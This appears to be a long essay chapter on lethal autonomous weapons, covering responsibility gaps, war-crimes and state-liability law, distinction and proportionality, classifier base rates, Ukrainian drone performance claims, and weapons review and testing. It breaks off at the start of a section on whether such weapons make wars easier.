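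Some people do seem to object on principle. Jungherr and colleagues cite 2026 research by Horowitz and Maxey, which found that part of the opposition reflects moral conviction about removing humans from life-and-death decisions, while part depends on how well people expect the weapons to work. The two are easy to confuse in a poll, because someone who agrees that machines should never be allowed to kill may object on principle or may be picturing a machine that shoots the wrong person.

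The experiments suggest that much of the present opposition to autonomous weapons would disappear if armies could show that the weapons made fewer mistakes, or if an enemy used them first. This is a serious problem for Sparrow's argument from convention and for the appeal to the Martens clause, because both depend on the public continuing to object even to accurate weapons.

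## Finding who answers for a wrongful killing

Many people oppose autonomous weapons because they think nobody would be accountable for what they do. Greater accuracy only partly answers this objection, because even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill a person it should have spared. The victim's family, government and perhaps a prosecutor will then want to know who is to blame. When a machine causes such a death and nobody can fairly be blamed, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

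Two incidents in Ukraine have made the problem less hypothetical. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to the area, but its onboard AI reportedly selected the object it struck. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. It quotes the Ukrainian manufacturer as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Anyone who tried to surrender there would presumably have died too. The paper concludes that the law needs rules that reach beyond individual intent.

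### Sparrow's three candidates

The term "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, whose article *The responsibility gap* (2004) dealt with learning machines in general. Matthias argued that we may blame makers or operators for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory comes to follow rules that nobody wrote or can fully predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm they do.

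Robert Sparrow made the corresponding argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for each death in it. Killing people without anyone having to answer for it, he argues, would treat their lives as worthless. His example is an unmanned aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this not by mistake but because it has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible for the deaths.

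The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might sometimes attack the wrong people, the buyer took over that risk. Also, the more autonomous the machine is, the less its makers determine what it does, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of a grown child. The commander accepted a risk when he sent the weapon, as he does when he fires shells that may go astray. But the more the weapon's choices depend on its own workings, the less they express his orders, and at some point blaming him becomes unfair. The machine itself could be held responsible only if it could be punished, which would require that it could suffer. It would then be a person in the moral sense, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Since none of the three can bear the responsibility, Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong.

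Sparrow's opening condition is too strict. Shells with faulty fuses have killed civilians without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude from this that artillery is unjust. His argument needs only the weaker condition that an army may not adopt a way of killing that regularly leaves nobody to answer for wrongful deaths.

The step about programmers shifts responsibility rather than removing it. If the makers disclosed a danger, some official read the warning and bought the weapon anyway, and Sparrow's list omits him. The step about the commander has a similar weakness, because a person can be at fault for releasing something unpredictable. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open is at fault even though he does not control whom the tiger bites. Hardly anyone disputes the step about the machine.

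Who answers for a killing also depends partly on whether the weapon keeps learning. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which developers train once and can then test, from systems that update themselves in use. It notes that the incidents in Ukraine did not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data. Matthias's argument was about machines that do adapt. It is much weaker for a weapon with fixed software, because the makers can at least measure how often the weapon goes wrong, even if they cannot explain each error.

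### Error rates, control and fewer deaths

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller build on that kind of measurement in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build a bridge to a standard that allows a small risk of collapse, and Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set a similar standard for weapons, with a tolerated rate of wrongful killings for each weapon and setting. Suppose the rate is 2 in 1,000 attacks in open country. If the weapon does worse because the maker fell short of the specification, the maker is to blame. If an officer uses it in a town instead, the officer is to blame. If everyone keeps to the standard and someone is still wrongfully killed, nobody is to blame for that death, but the authority must defend the rate it chose. Simpson and Müller consider a weapon permissible if it distributes the risks of war fairly, and they think some autonomous weapons will.

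This standard is a good answer to the charge that nobody is responsible, but it is hard to apply. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2 in 1,000, a tester needs about 1,500 trials without an error, in conditions like those of the battle. An enemy who learns what fools the sensor will change those conditions. The authority that sets the rate will usually belong to the government that wants the weapon, while the people exposed to it live in another country. Nobody can tell from one killing whether the tolerated rate has been exceeded, so the standard works only if somebody counts the wrongful killings.

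In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can still have control over a harm when something else makes the last decision. When a commander sends a platoon to attack a village, each soldier decides when to fire, but whether the village is attacked still depends on the commander's order. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has the same kind of control, and the weapon, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse. Stop Killer Robots stated in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Himmelreich's account suggests that the commander can have the control that responsibility needs at the moment of launch.

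But blame also requires knowledge. Devitt (2023) lists the usual conditions in *Meaningful Human Command*: the person must be free, informed, able to decide and reasonably able to foresee the consequences. Himmelreich's argument therefore leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, for harms that the commander could have prevented by not launching but had no good reason to expect.

Perhaps that smaller gap is tolerable. Suppose that on some task soldiers would wrongly kill thirty people, with someone to blame each time, and a machine would wrongly kill ten, with nobody to blame. It would be odd to tell the twenty people spared that using soldiers would have been morally better. Sparrow can reply that respect for persons is not a matter of totals. A more practical reply is that fear of blame helps keep error rates down, so the machine's toll may rise above ten. Even so, the argument does not support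 an outright ban on its own, as Cantrell also concludes. It does show that a government which fields these weapons has to arrange in advance for somebody to answer for them.

### What the law covers

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. The accused must have meant to cause the death or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have taken this to exclude recklessness, which means consciously running an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that a "wilful" attack on civilians could be a reckless one, though not a merely negligent one. The law of war crimes therefore covers a soldier who sends a drone at people he knows to be protected, and in some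 courts one who does not care whether they are. It does not cover honest mistakes, even negligent ones.

Even without autonomous weapons, unintended killings can go unprosecuted. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for another building, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying that an unintended attack was not a war crime. Such cases will become more common if autonomous weapons replace both deliberate killings and human errors with software errors.

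Command responsibility can reach officers who did not order a crime, but only if a subordinate committed one. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under his effective control commit a crime, he knew or should have known about it, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which prosecutors lack elsewhere. The doctrine would cover a colonel who ignores reports that his drone operators are hunting civilians. It would not cover him if only a drone were at fault, because a drone cannot commit a crime. Some lawyers propose extending the doctrine to machines by analogy. That would take new law, and a drafter would do better to create a separate offence of negligently deploying a weapon.

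A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no individual is guilty. Digital Watch quotes the expert group's 2022 report as confirming this for autonomous weapons. Reparation is hard to collect, though. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that a state keeps its immunity from foreign courts even when people sue it over war crimes, so relatives usually depend on their own government to bring a claim, often years after the war. The state also owes nothing for civilian deaths that the law permits as proportionate. Governments sometimes pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did when it paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988.

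Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) starts from the gap in criminal law. An autonomous weapon may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that, just as industrial accidents led courts to develop the law of compensation, these weapons call for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state must pay whether or not an individual is guilty. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians. Her proposal would give victims money and governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons. But it would not give anyone the satisfaction of a conviction, and a rich state could treat the payments as a routine expense. It also needs a tribunal or claims commission, which the states that build these weapons would have to accept.

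### Four soldiers come out of a wood

In an invented case that involves all these rules, a battalion sends a drone over a wood held by enemy infantry. The target profile is a person carrying a rifle, and the approved settings confine the drone to one square kilometre and thirty minutes. Jamming cuts the video link, as the battalion expected. After twenty-five minutes, four soldiers walk out of the trees with their hands up and their rifles slung across their backs, and the drone kills them. It has stayed within its area and time limit, and the soldiers matched its target profile. In trials before the army bought the drone, its software recognised raised hands and broke off the attack 97 times in 100, but the actors in those trials had all put their rifles on the ground.

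The situation is plausible. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, who gives surrender as an ordinary example of how a lawful target becomes a protected person while a weapon is in the air. Unlike Sparrow's machine, this one has no motives, only a profile that does not fit the circumstances.

The designer knew that a rifle triggers an attack and that the software missed some surrenders. He did not want prisoners killed, and he did his work long before the battle, so a war crimes charge would fail. A civil claim for a defective product is more plausible, but in the United States it would face serious obstacles. The Supreme Court has protected military contractors who follow the government's specifications and warn it of known dangers, and in 1992 an appeals court dismissed a suit against the makers of the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system. The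 designer's company would face serious legal risk only if it had hidden the results or delivered something worse than it had promised.

The tester knew, or could have noticed, that no actor had kept his rifle. If he wrote this down, he did his job and passed the knowledge up the chain. If he left it out to please a superior, he may have broken rules on official records and could lose his post or face a charge under national law. If the weapon kept learning after the trials, even an honest report might have been out of date by the time the weapon flew.

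The reviewing lawyer had to say whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. States that have joined the 1977 protocol must carry out such a review. He saw the figure of 97% and could have approved the drone only for places where surrender was unlikely, or only with a working video link. If he attached no condition, he gave poor advice, which may damage his career, but a criminal court would require proof that he meant to assist a crime. The review is also normally secret, so nobody outside the ministry will learn what he wrote.

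The commander knew that there were infantry in the wood and that he would lose the link. Whether he knew about the missed surrenders depends on what was in the manual. He did not intend to kill men who had given up, so the International Criminal Court could not convict him. If enemy soldiers had been surrendering in that wood all week, a court that accepts recklessness might convict him. Otherwise, he could realistically be charged only with negligent killing or dereliction of duty in a court of his own army, and he has a good defence because his superiors had approved every setting he used.

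The state is in a weaker position than any of these people, because what each of them knew counts as its knowledge. It cannot argue in its defence that the man with the test report never met the man with the launcher. The 1977 protocol forbids attacks on a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The state's lawyers could argue that, with no link, nobody could have recognised anything. A tribunal ought to reject this, because otherwise armies could escape the duty by removing the observer. If it did, the state would owe compensation, probably to the enemy government and probably after a long delay. Crootof's 2016 proposal would cover the four deaths, but her later one would not, because it concerns harm to civilians.

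Suppose the same thing happens a week later with the same profile. An officer who has read a report of the first killing knows that the drone attacks soldiers who surrender with slung rifles, so he is at least reckless if he launches it again over similar troops. He may even be aware that such deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events, which is the Rome Statute's test. But if nobody investigated the first killing, he would not know about the danger, and the second would be another accident.

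### What a rule has to add

The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already included the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and no government at the Geneva talks disputes it. The principle is worth stating because it stops an officer from claiming in defence that the drone was responsible. But it does not help a prosecutor choose among the people in the case above, each of whom can blame the next.

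The draft went further and required states to provide controls that operators can understand, along with instructions and training. States also had to have effective internal mechanisms for "the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that might involve violations. By 3 September 2026 the quoted words were gone. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had cut the paragraph to its essence so as not to interfere in states' internal matters. The British delegate pointed out that the sentence no longer specified what the mechanisms were for. According to that afternoon's transcript, Russia wanted states to be "encouraged" to have them, while Panama wanted to keep "must". The American delegate proposed "need to", arguing that "must" belonged only where a legal duty already existed.

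Ukraine had argued earlier in the week that the duty to investigate is already customary law. Both delegations were partly right. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but that duty may not apply to the killing of the four soldiers, which is not a suspected war crime because nobody seems to have intended it. A new rule should therefore apply whenever an autonomous weapon kills or injures someone whom the law protects, and require the state to find out why, whether or not it suspects a crime.

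An investigator needs records. Pakistan's delegate said he could not see how to ensure accountability without traceability, while Israel's objected that the word set no clear standard. At an earlier session, according to the United Nations transcript, Britain pointed out that "traceability" does not normally cover tracing a weapon back to a decision maker. A drafter should therefore ask explicitly for a record of who made the decision, as well as for the technical record. An explosive drone destroys its own memory, and jamming may stop it from transmitting, so the army must store the software version, target profile, settings, test results and launch order elsewhere. The United Nations transcript also records Turkey's statement that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data. A rule can partly accommodate this concern by letting a security-cleared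 investigator examine the software without publishing it.

Naming the decision makers is more controversial. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which a patient sets out what doctors may do once he can no longer decide. Commanders would work with the weapon in exercises and simulations, which would be slowed down where it acts too fast for people to follow. They would then record what the weapon may do and who has authorised it. Somebody could also sign for how a swarm's drones will combine their readings into one decision, since engineers and commanders choose this long before the flight, as the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* points out.

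The person who signs could become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a system he had little control over. A fair rule would make a named officer responsible for each decision (the purchase, the review, the settings, the launch) and guarantee him the test results, the time to read them and the right to refuse.

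An army that investigates a killing by a weapon it launched has a conflict of interest, though its investigation is better than none. Help Net Security calls for an international agreement that gives authority to investigate incidents. States that removed the word "investigation" from a non-binding text will not accept foreign inspectors soon, so a first protocol might instead require an investigator outside the chain of command and a report to the other parties. It should also require the state to compensate victims' families, even when no one is at fault. An honest investigation of the killing at the wood may find that everyone acted reasonably on what he knew, but the four families would still have lost someone who had surrendered.

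## Checking whether a machine can follow the law of war

The software of the drone in the wood was good at recognising rifles but less good at recognising surrender, so the drone killed four men who had surrendered. A soldier who lets a drone choose among possible targets can fulfil his duties only if it chooses targets he could lawfully have chosen himself.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. That person must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. Whether this is possible depends largely on the kind of target the weapon is meant to detect.

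### Tanks and pickup trucks

An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars nearly always meet this test, and few civilian things look or sound like them. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of one type of submarine, to use the ICRC's example, is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. An incoming missile is even easier to identify, because hardly anything else flies so low and fast towards a warship.

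A pickup truck that takes soldiers to the front is a lawful target during the trip, but it may be carrying a family the next day. Its status depends on how people are using it, which a camera in the air may not be able to detect. A bridge can become a target because enemy troops are about to cross it, so the attacker needs some information about their intentions, which no target profile contains.

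A weapon that targets tanks can also make mistakes. A wrecked tank keeps its shape after it has lost all military value, and children climb on wrecks. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks as decoys, and attacking these wastes drones but hurts nobody unless people are nearby. A commander can at least list most of these possible mistakes before the launch and choose a place where they are unlikely.

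### Fighters, civilians and people out of the fight

No complete list of visible features could tell a machine which people it may lawfully attack. Uniforms help, but mud, distance and darkness can hide them, and many fighters wear none. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities also depends partly on what he intends. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him as a fighter if he is taking the weapons to the enemy but not if he wants them for himself, even though the two thefts would look the same on film. In case of doubt, the 1977 protocol requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian, so a weapon would also have to measure its own uncertainty reliably.

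There is no agreed sign for surrender. Some states, including France and Belgium, take a white flag to mean surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, take it as a request to talk. A sensor could confuse a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands with one bringing a rifle to his shoulder. A wounded man may lie still, thrash about in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

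The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks a commander could break this rule by sending out a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or wounds, because he would have to expect it to strike soldiers already out of the fight.

A machine that recognised lawful targets perfectly might still kill people whom most soldiers would refuse to shoot. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, an analyst who served in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. She was arguably taking a direct part in hostilities, and so a lawful target. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a machine programmed to attack every lawful target might have.

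### Weighing harm and taking care

A drone may correctly identify a tank parked beside a block of flats, but attacking it may still be disproportionate. To judge that, somebody has to estimate both the civilian harm and the military advantage.

Software can use the warhead, the type of building and the time of day to estimate how many people an explosion would injure, although a camera cannot count people indoors. The estimate of harm must also include indirect harm the attacker can reasonably foresee, such as the deaths of patients in a hospital that loses its electricity.

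Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the battle plan. Destroying a bridge may decide the battle if an enemy column is an hour away, but may achieve nothing if the column has already crossed. Many Western states also assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, so the value of hitting one radar may depend on the air raid planned to follow. The ICRC accepts this reasoning when several strikes are meant to destroy one target, such as an air-defence system. Otherwise, it wants the attacker to justify each strike of an autonomous weapon separately.

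Someone then has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying the radar would justify. People are not very good at this either. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues presented hypothetical attacks to military officers and academic experts and found wide disagreement, so it is hard to say how often a machine would get the answer wrong. But the machine would only apply a number a person had chosen, so it is better to ask whether a person can sensibly choose that number before knowing the target, place and time.

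A commander can sometimes weigh the possible harm against the value of a target in advance. He might set the drone to attack no vehicle within 200 metres of a building, after judging that destroying even the least valuable tank would justify any harm still possible beyond that distance. The drone then has to measure a distance, which it does well. This setting suits open country, but in a town it would leave the drone with almost nothing to attack.

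The duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack that has become unlawful, and a machine could do this better than a person. Devitt describes a projectile that turns away because a child has walked into the target building. No human operator could react as fast. Software that can only cancel attacks also raises few of the difficulties above, because its mistakes would spare people, so even those who want to ban autonomous weapons could welcome it.

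Other precautions do not involve the weapon's software. A commander may have to wait until a market has closed, warn residents or use a different weapon. The ICRC holds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. If the commander could feasibly have used a remotely piloted drone whose pilot could have stopped the attack in time to spare civilians, the law may have required its use.

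### Arkin's case and the ICRC's

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. He begins with soldiers' misconduct. When US Army researchers surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to having mistreated civilians or damaged property needlessly, and mistreatment was more common among troops with high levels of anger.

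In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin argues that a robot has no anger, could have better sensors than a soldier, and could combine information from more sources before firing. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report abuses. He would accept such weapons only once they outperform soldiers in avoiding civilian casualties.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* adds that a robot need not act out of fear for its life. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has perhaps two seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a father taking a child to hospital, and he may die if he guesses wrong. A robot could wait, risking only its own destruction. In Arkin's design, the software blocks the weapon from firing unless every programmed legal condition is met, although a human operator can override it.

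The argument about fear is convincing, but it also applies to a remotely controlled robot, whose operator is just as safe. The block on firing is less convincing, because a rule against shooting the wounded saves nobody if the sensors fail to distinguish a wounded man from one lying in ambush. Robert Sparrow makes this objection to Arkin in *Robots and respect*, where he discusses the limits of machine perception and the importance of context. The machine's level of caution is also a setting, and an army that is losing a battle has a strong reason to lower it.

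O'Connell gives a different reply in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*: nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. A weapon programmed to attack members of Islamic State might learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian government calls the protesters terrorists too and much of the data about the two groups would look alike. Like Matthias's argument about responsibility, this objection is much weaker against fixed software than against weapons that keep learning after launch.

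The ICRC doubts that the problem of recognition can be solved for attacks on people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine such attacks in a realistic combat situation without a significant risk of violations. This risk remains even when there are no civilians in the area, because soldiers can still be wounded or surrender.

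Arkin could answer that soldiers also carry a significant risk of violations. The ICRC's position does not depend on that comparison, because it concerns what the user can know at launch. Even if a weapon had a better average record than soldiers, its user could still be unable to say that its next strike will be lawful. Arkin cares about the total number of victims. If he is right about the future, a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons will one day lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented, so it matters what the evidence shows.

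### Ninety-nine fighters and ninety-nine civilians

A classifier is software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories. Suppose an army uses one that correctly flags 99% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians as fighters. In a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, it would flag 99 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians. Half the people attacked by a weapon that relied on it would be civilians, even though it classifies 99% of people correctly.

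The cause is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. If F is the number of fighters, C the number of civilians, s the share of fighters caught and f the share of civilians wrongly flagged, the proportion of civilians among the people flagged is fC ÷ (fC + sF). The same classifier gives very different results as civilians leave:

| Place | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
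|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Town after most people have fled | 100 | 900 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| Nearly empty battlefield | 100 | 10 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the seller also says where it applies. In the full town, to reduce civilians to 1% of the people flagged, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate. Engineers can make a classifier stricter, but it will then miss more fighters, which the army buying it may not accept.

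A drone that stays in the air poses a further problem because it scans the same people repeatedly. If each scan had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a civilian, ten scans would flag nearly 10% of civilians at least once. Errors are usually less independent than that. The classifier may misidentify farmers carrying long tools every time but nobody else, in which case a second scan would not protect the farmers.

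A soldier who mistook 1% of civilians for fighters would do just as badly in the town. But soldiers usually know that most people around them are civilians, and they can ask for more evidence before they shoot. Programmers can build similar caution into a weapon if they have a good estimate of how many of the people there are civilians.

Using the weapon on a battlefield with no civilians is more dangerous than it appears from the bottom row of the table. Suppose that 20 of the 100 enemy soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. They still look like enemy soldiers, so a classifier that recognises only soldiers will flag nearly all of them. About a fifth of its targets will then be people whom the law protects. Keeping civilians out of the area removes most of the danger when the weapon targets tanks, but leaves a large part of it when the weapon targets people.

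### What hit rates in Ukraine measure

Most of the public battlefield data concern autonomous final guidance. A pilot flies a small drone by video link, finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software steers the last part of the flight even if jamming cuts the link. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, since the pilot has chosen the target, but people often cite its success as evidence of what AI can do.

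The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that Breaking Defense (2025) covered in March. The study put drones' success rate at about 10–20% without autonomous guidance and 70–80% with it, so an army might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, several of whom confirmed them, not from a count of flights. The study also reports that highly skilled pilots gain less from the software, since they succeed 30–50% of the time without it.

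Manufacturers give similar figures. Trimble (2026), in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, reports a claim by the president of Shield AI, an American company, that weapons with its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time, against less than 5% for satellite-guided munitions under jamming. The data come from the company, which sells the software. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, reports a Ukrainian developer's claim that its guidance module makes strikes two to four times as effective.

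Soldiers' accounts are less consistent. According to RBC-Ukraine, one module hit its target in all of its first ten test launches, but a pilot in a brigade that bought it said that only about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. A module that hit half the time would have only about a one in a thousand chance of hitting ten out of ten, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference, and combat was probably harder than the trials. Jamming cannot be the only difficulty. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable and are immune to jamming, but Army Technology reports that they may miss as much as 80% of the time.

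Final guidance probably makes a hit much more likely, though nobody has measured the improvement well. But a strike counts as a hit whenever the drone reaches what the pilot marked, even if that was a plumber's van. Better guidance doesn't correct his choice of target, so a more reliable drone will kill more of the people he wrongly selects.

Ukraine's Hornet drones are closer to being autonomous weapons. Experts quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs the drones onto military targets as they find them. The developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance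 and targeting.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, maintains that a human still decides on each strike, while reporting a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since the beginning of 2026. Both can be true if a human decides to launch the drone and the software then picks the vehicle, but in that case nobody has decided to attack that particular vehicle. Many of the targets are supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea, and lorries are among the targets a camera can most easily mistake for civilian traffic.

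No published data show how often Hornets, or any other drones with AI targeting, have struck the wrong vehicle or person. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* gives the Ukrainian defence minister's total of 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, each confirmed by video. The video can show that a vehicle exploded, but to find out who was in it, an investigator would usually have to visit the place and speak to witnesses, and most of these places were under Russian control. The reviewers also belong to the side that carried out the attack.

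### Mistakes that people make

Armies have not measured their soldiers' mistakes much better. The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of those deaths may have been lawful, because the law permits civilian harm that is not excessive. Many others seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence. If official figures for human attacks can be so inaccurate, nobody should rely on a ministry's or a manufacturer's figures for machines.

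Fear and anger explain only some human errors. In August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American personnel used a drone to follow a car through the city for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber and his water containers for explosives, and launched a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The recent bombing no doubt made them readier to see a threat. But software given the same footage would also have had to infer why a man was loading containers into a car, and machines are worst at this kind of judgement.

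Arkin's case is stronger for attacks on vehicles. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action in the 1991 Gulf War, and many of those 35 were in armoured vehicles that their own side had misidentified. The war took place largely in open desert, where civilians were few and the targets had distinctive shapes, so a machine might well have made fewer mistakes. For attacks on people, there is no reliable error rate for soldiers or for machines, so Arkin's condition for accepting these weapons has not been met, and nobody can yet show that it never will be.

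### Weapons reviews

The lawyer who reviews a new weapon under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol has to consider its normal or expected use. If users could not direct the weapon at a specific military target or limit its effects even in that use, it is indiscriminate by nature and the state may not use it at all. Otherwise, the reviewer can approve it with conditions, such as using it only on the open sea, only against tanks or for no longer than thirty minutes.

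Whoever reviews a weapon must be able to predict what it will do. The ICRC considers that a weapon fails the review if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its results, since using it would amount to firing blind. It takes a similar view of swarms whose behaviour emerges from interactions between drones, and of systems that change how they function after launch.

Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers continually retrain their target recognition models because the Russians keep changing their decoys and camouflage. Each new version may attack slightly different things. The ICRC says that any modification affecting how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. The expert group dropped this point from its text in September 2026. A full legal review could hardly keep up with weekly updates. A workable compromise would be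 to require every new version to pass a fixed set of tests, including cases with civilian vehicles and people surrendering, before soldiers receive it, and to require a full review whenever the army changes the target profile or the area of use.

### What testing can show

Ukraine's trials of September 2026 show how far ordinary military testing is from checking whether a machine can follow the law of war. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies made the two hits needed to pass.

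A drone that hits its target only half the time would pass such a test half the time. That may be good enough for an army that needs to buy drones quickly. But the trial provides very little evidence about distinction, because the drones had to follow a vehicle without having to decide whether it was the right one. The published scenario had one kind of target and mentioned no civilian vehicles, decoys or people trying to surrender.

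More trials would not reveal errors in conditions that nobody thought to include. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts how American engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them because the engineers had trained it only on marines walking.

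Those errors would have harmed only the system's owners, but unfamiliar conditions can also make a machine attack when it should not. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes Ukrainian specialists who warn that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against civilians or its own side. One says the AI compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would.

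An enemy makes this worse by looking for whatever the testers missed. The enemy can paint a military lorry to resemble an ambulance or park it among buses. If it learns that a drone spares anyone with raised hands, some of its soldiers will raise their hands and keep fighting. Feigning surrender to kill is a war crime, but it happens, and the drone's owner will be tempted to switch the safeguard off. Soldiers face the same trick, but unlike an explosive drone, they can keep a man covered with their rifles while he comes forward to be searched.

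Devitt borrows a useful idea for designing tests from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Someone knows that a person is a civilian only if he would not have believed it had it been false. Devitt imagines a tank crew whose video feed shows civilians in front of a building. The enemy has faked the feed, but by chance there are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, yet they would have held it even if the street had been empty. A classifier can also be right by accident, for example if every fighter in its training pictures was standing in snow and it learned to recognise the snow.

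Testers should therefore change one fact at a time. The classification ought to change if they take away the rifle, raise the hands or bandage the leg, but not if they alter only the weather, the background or the colour of a jacket. This would expose many cases where the machine was right by accident, though only for changes that somebody thinks of trying. Devitt also suggests that a drone which normally combines several sources to identify a target may have to withdraw when jamming leaves it with only its own camera. A reviewer could make withdrawal a condition of approval, though the drone would then be much less useful under jamming.

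## Weighing the effects on war and security

Even lawful autonomous weapons could make the world more dangerous, for instance by making wars easier to start. They could also make it safer if they helped weak states deter strong ones. Both arguments concern the effects of many armies, police forces and armed groups owning these weapons, so a single attack is weak evidence for either.

People often blame or credit autonomy for effects that cheap drones have without it. In 2024 and 2025, Russian drone pilots killed almost 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the killings were crimes against humanity. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have saved these people, because the pilots watched them by video and chose to attack them. The case for such a ban therefore has to be based on what autonomy adds to a drone that a person could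 fly.

### Easier wars

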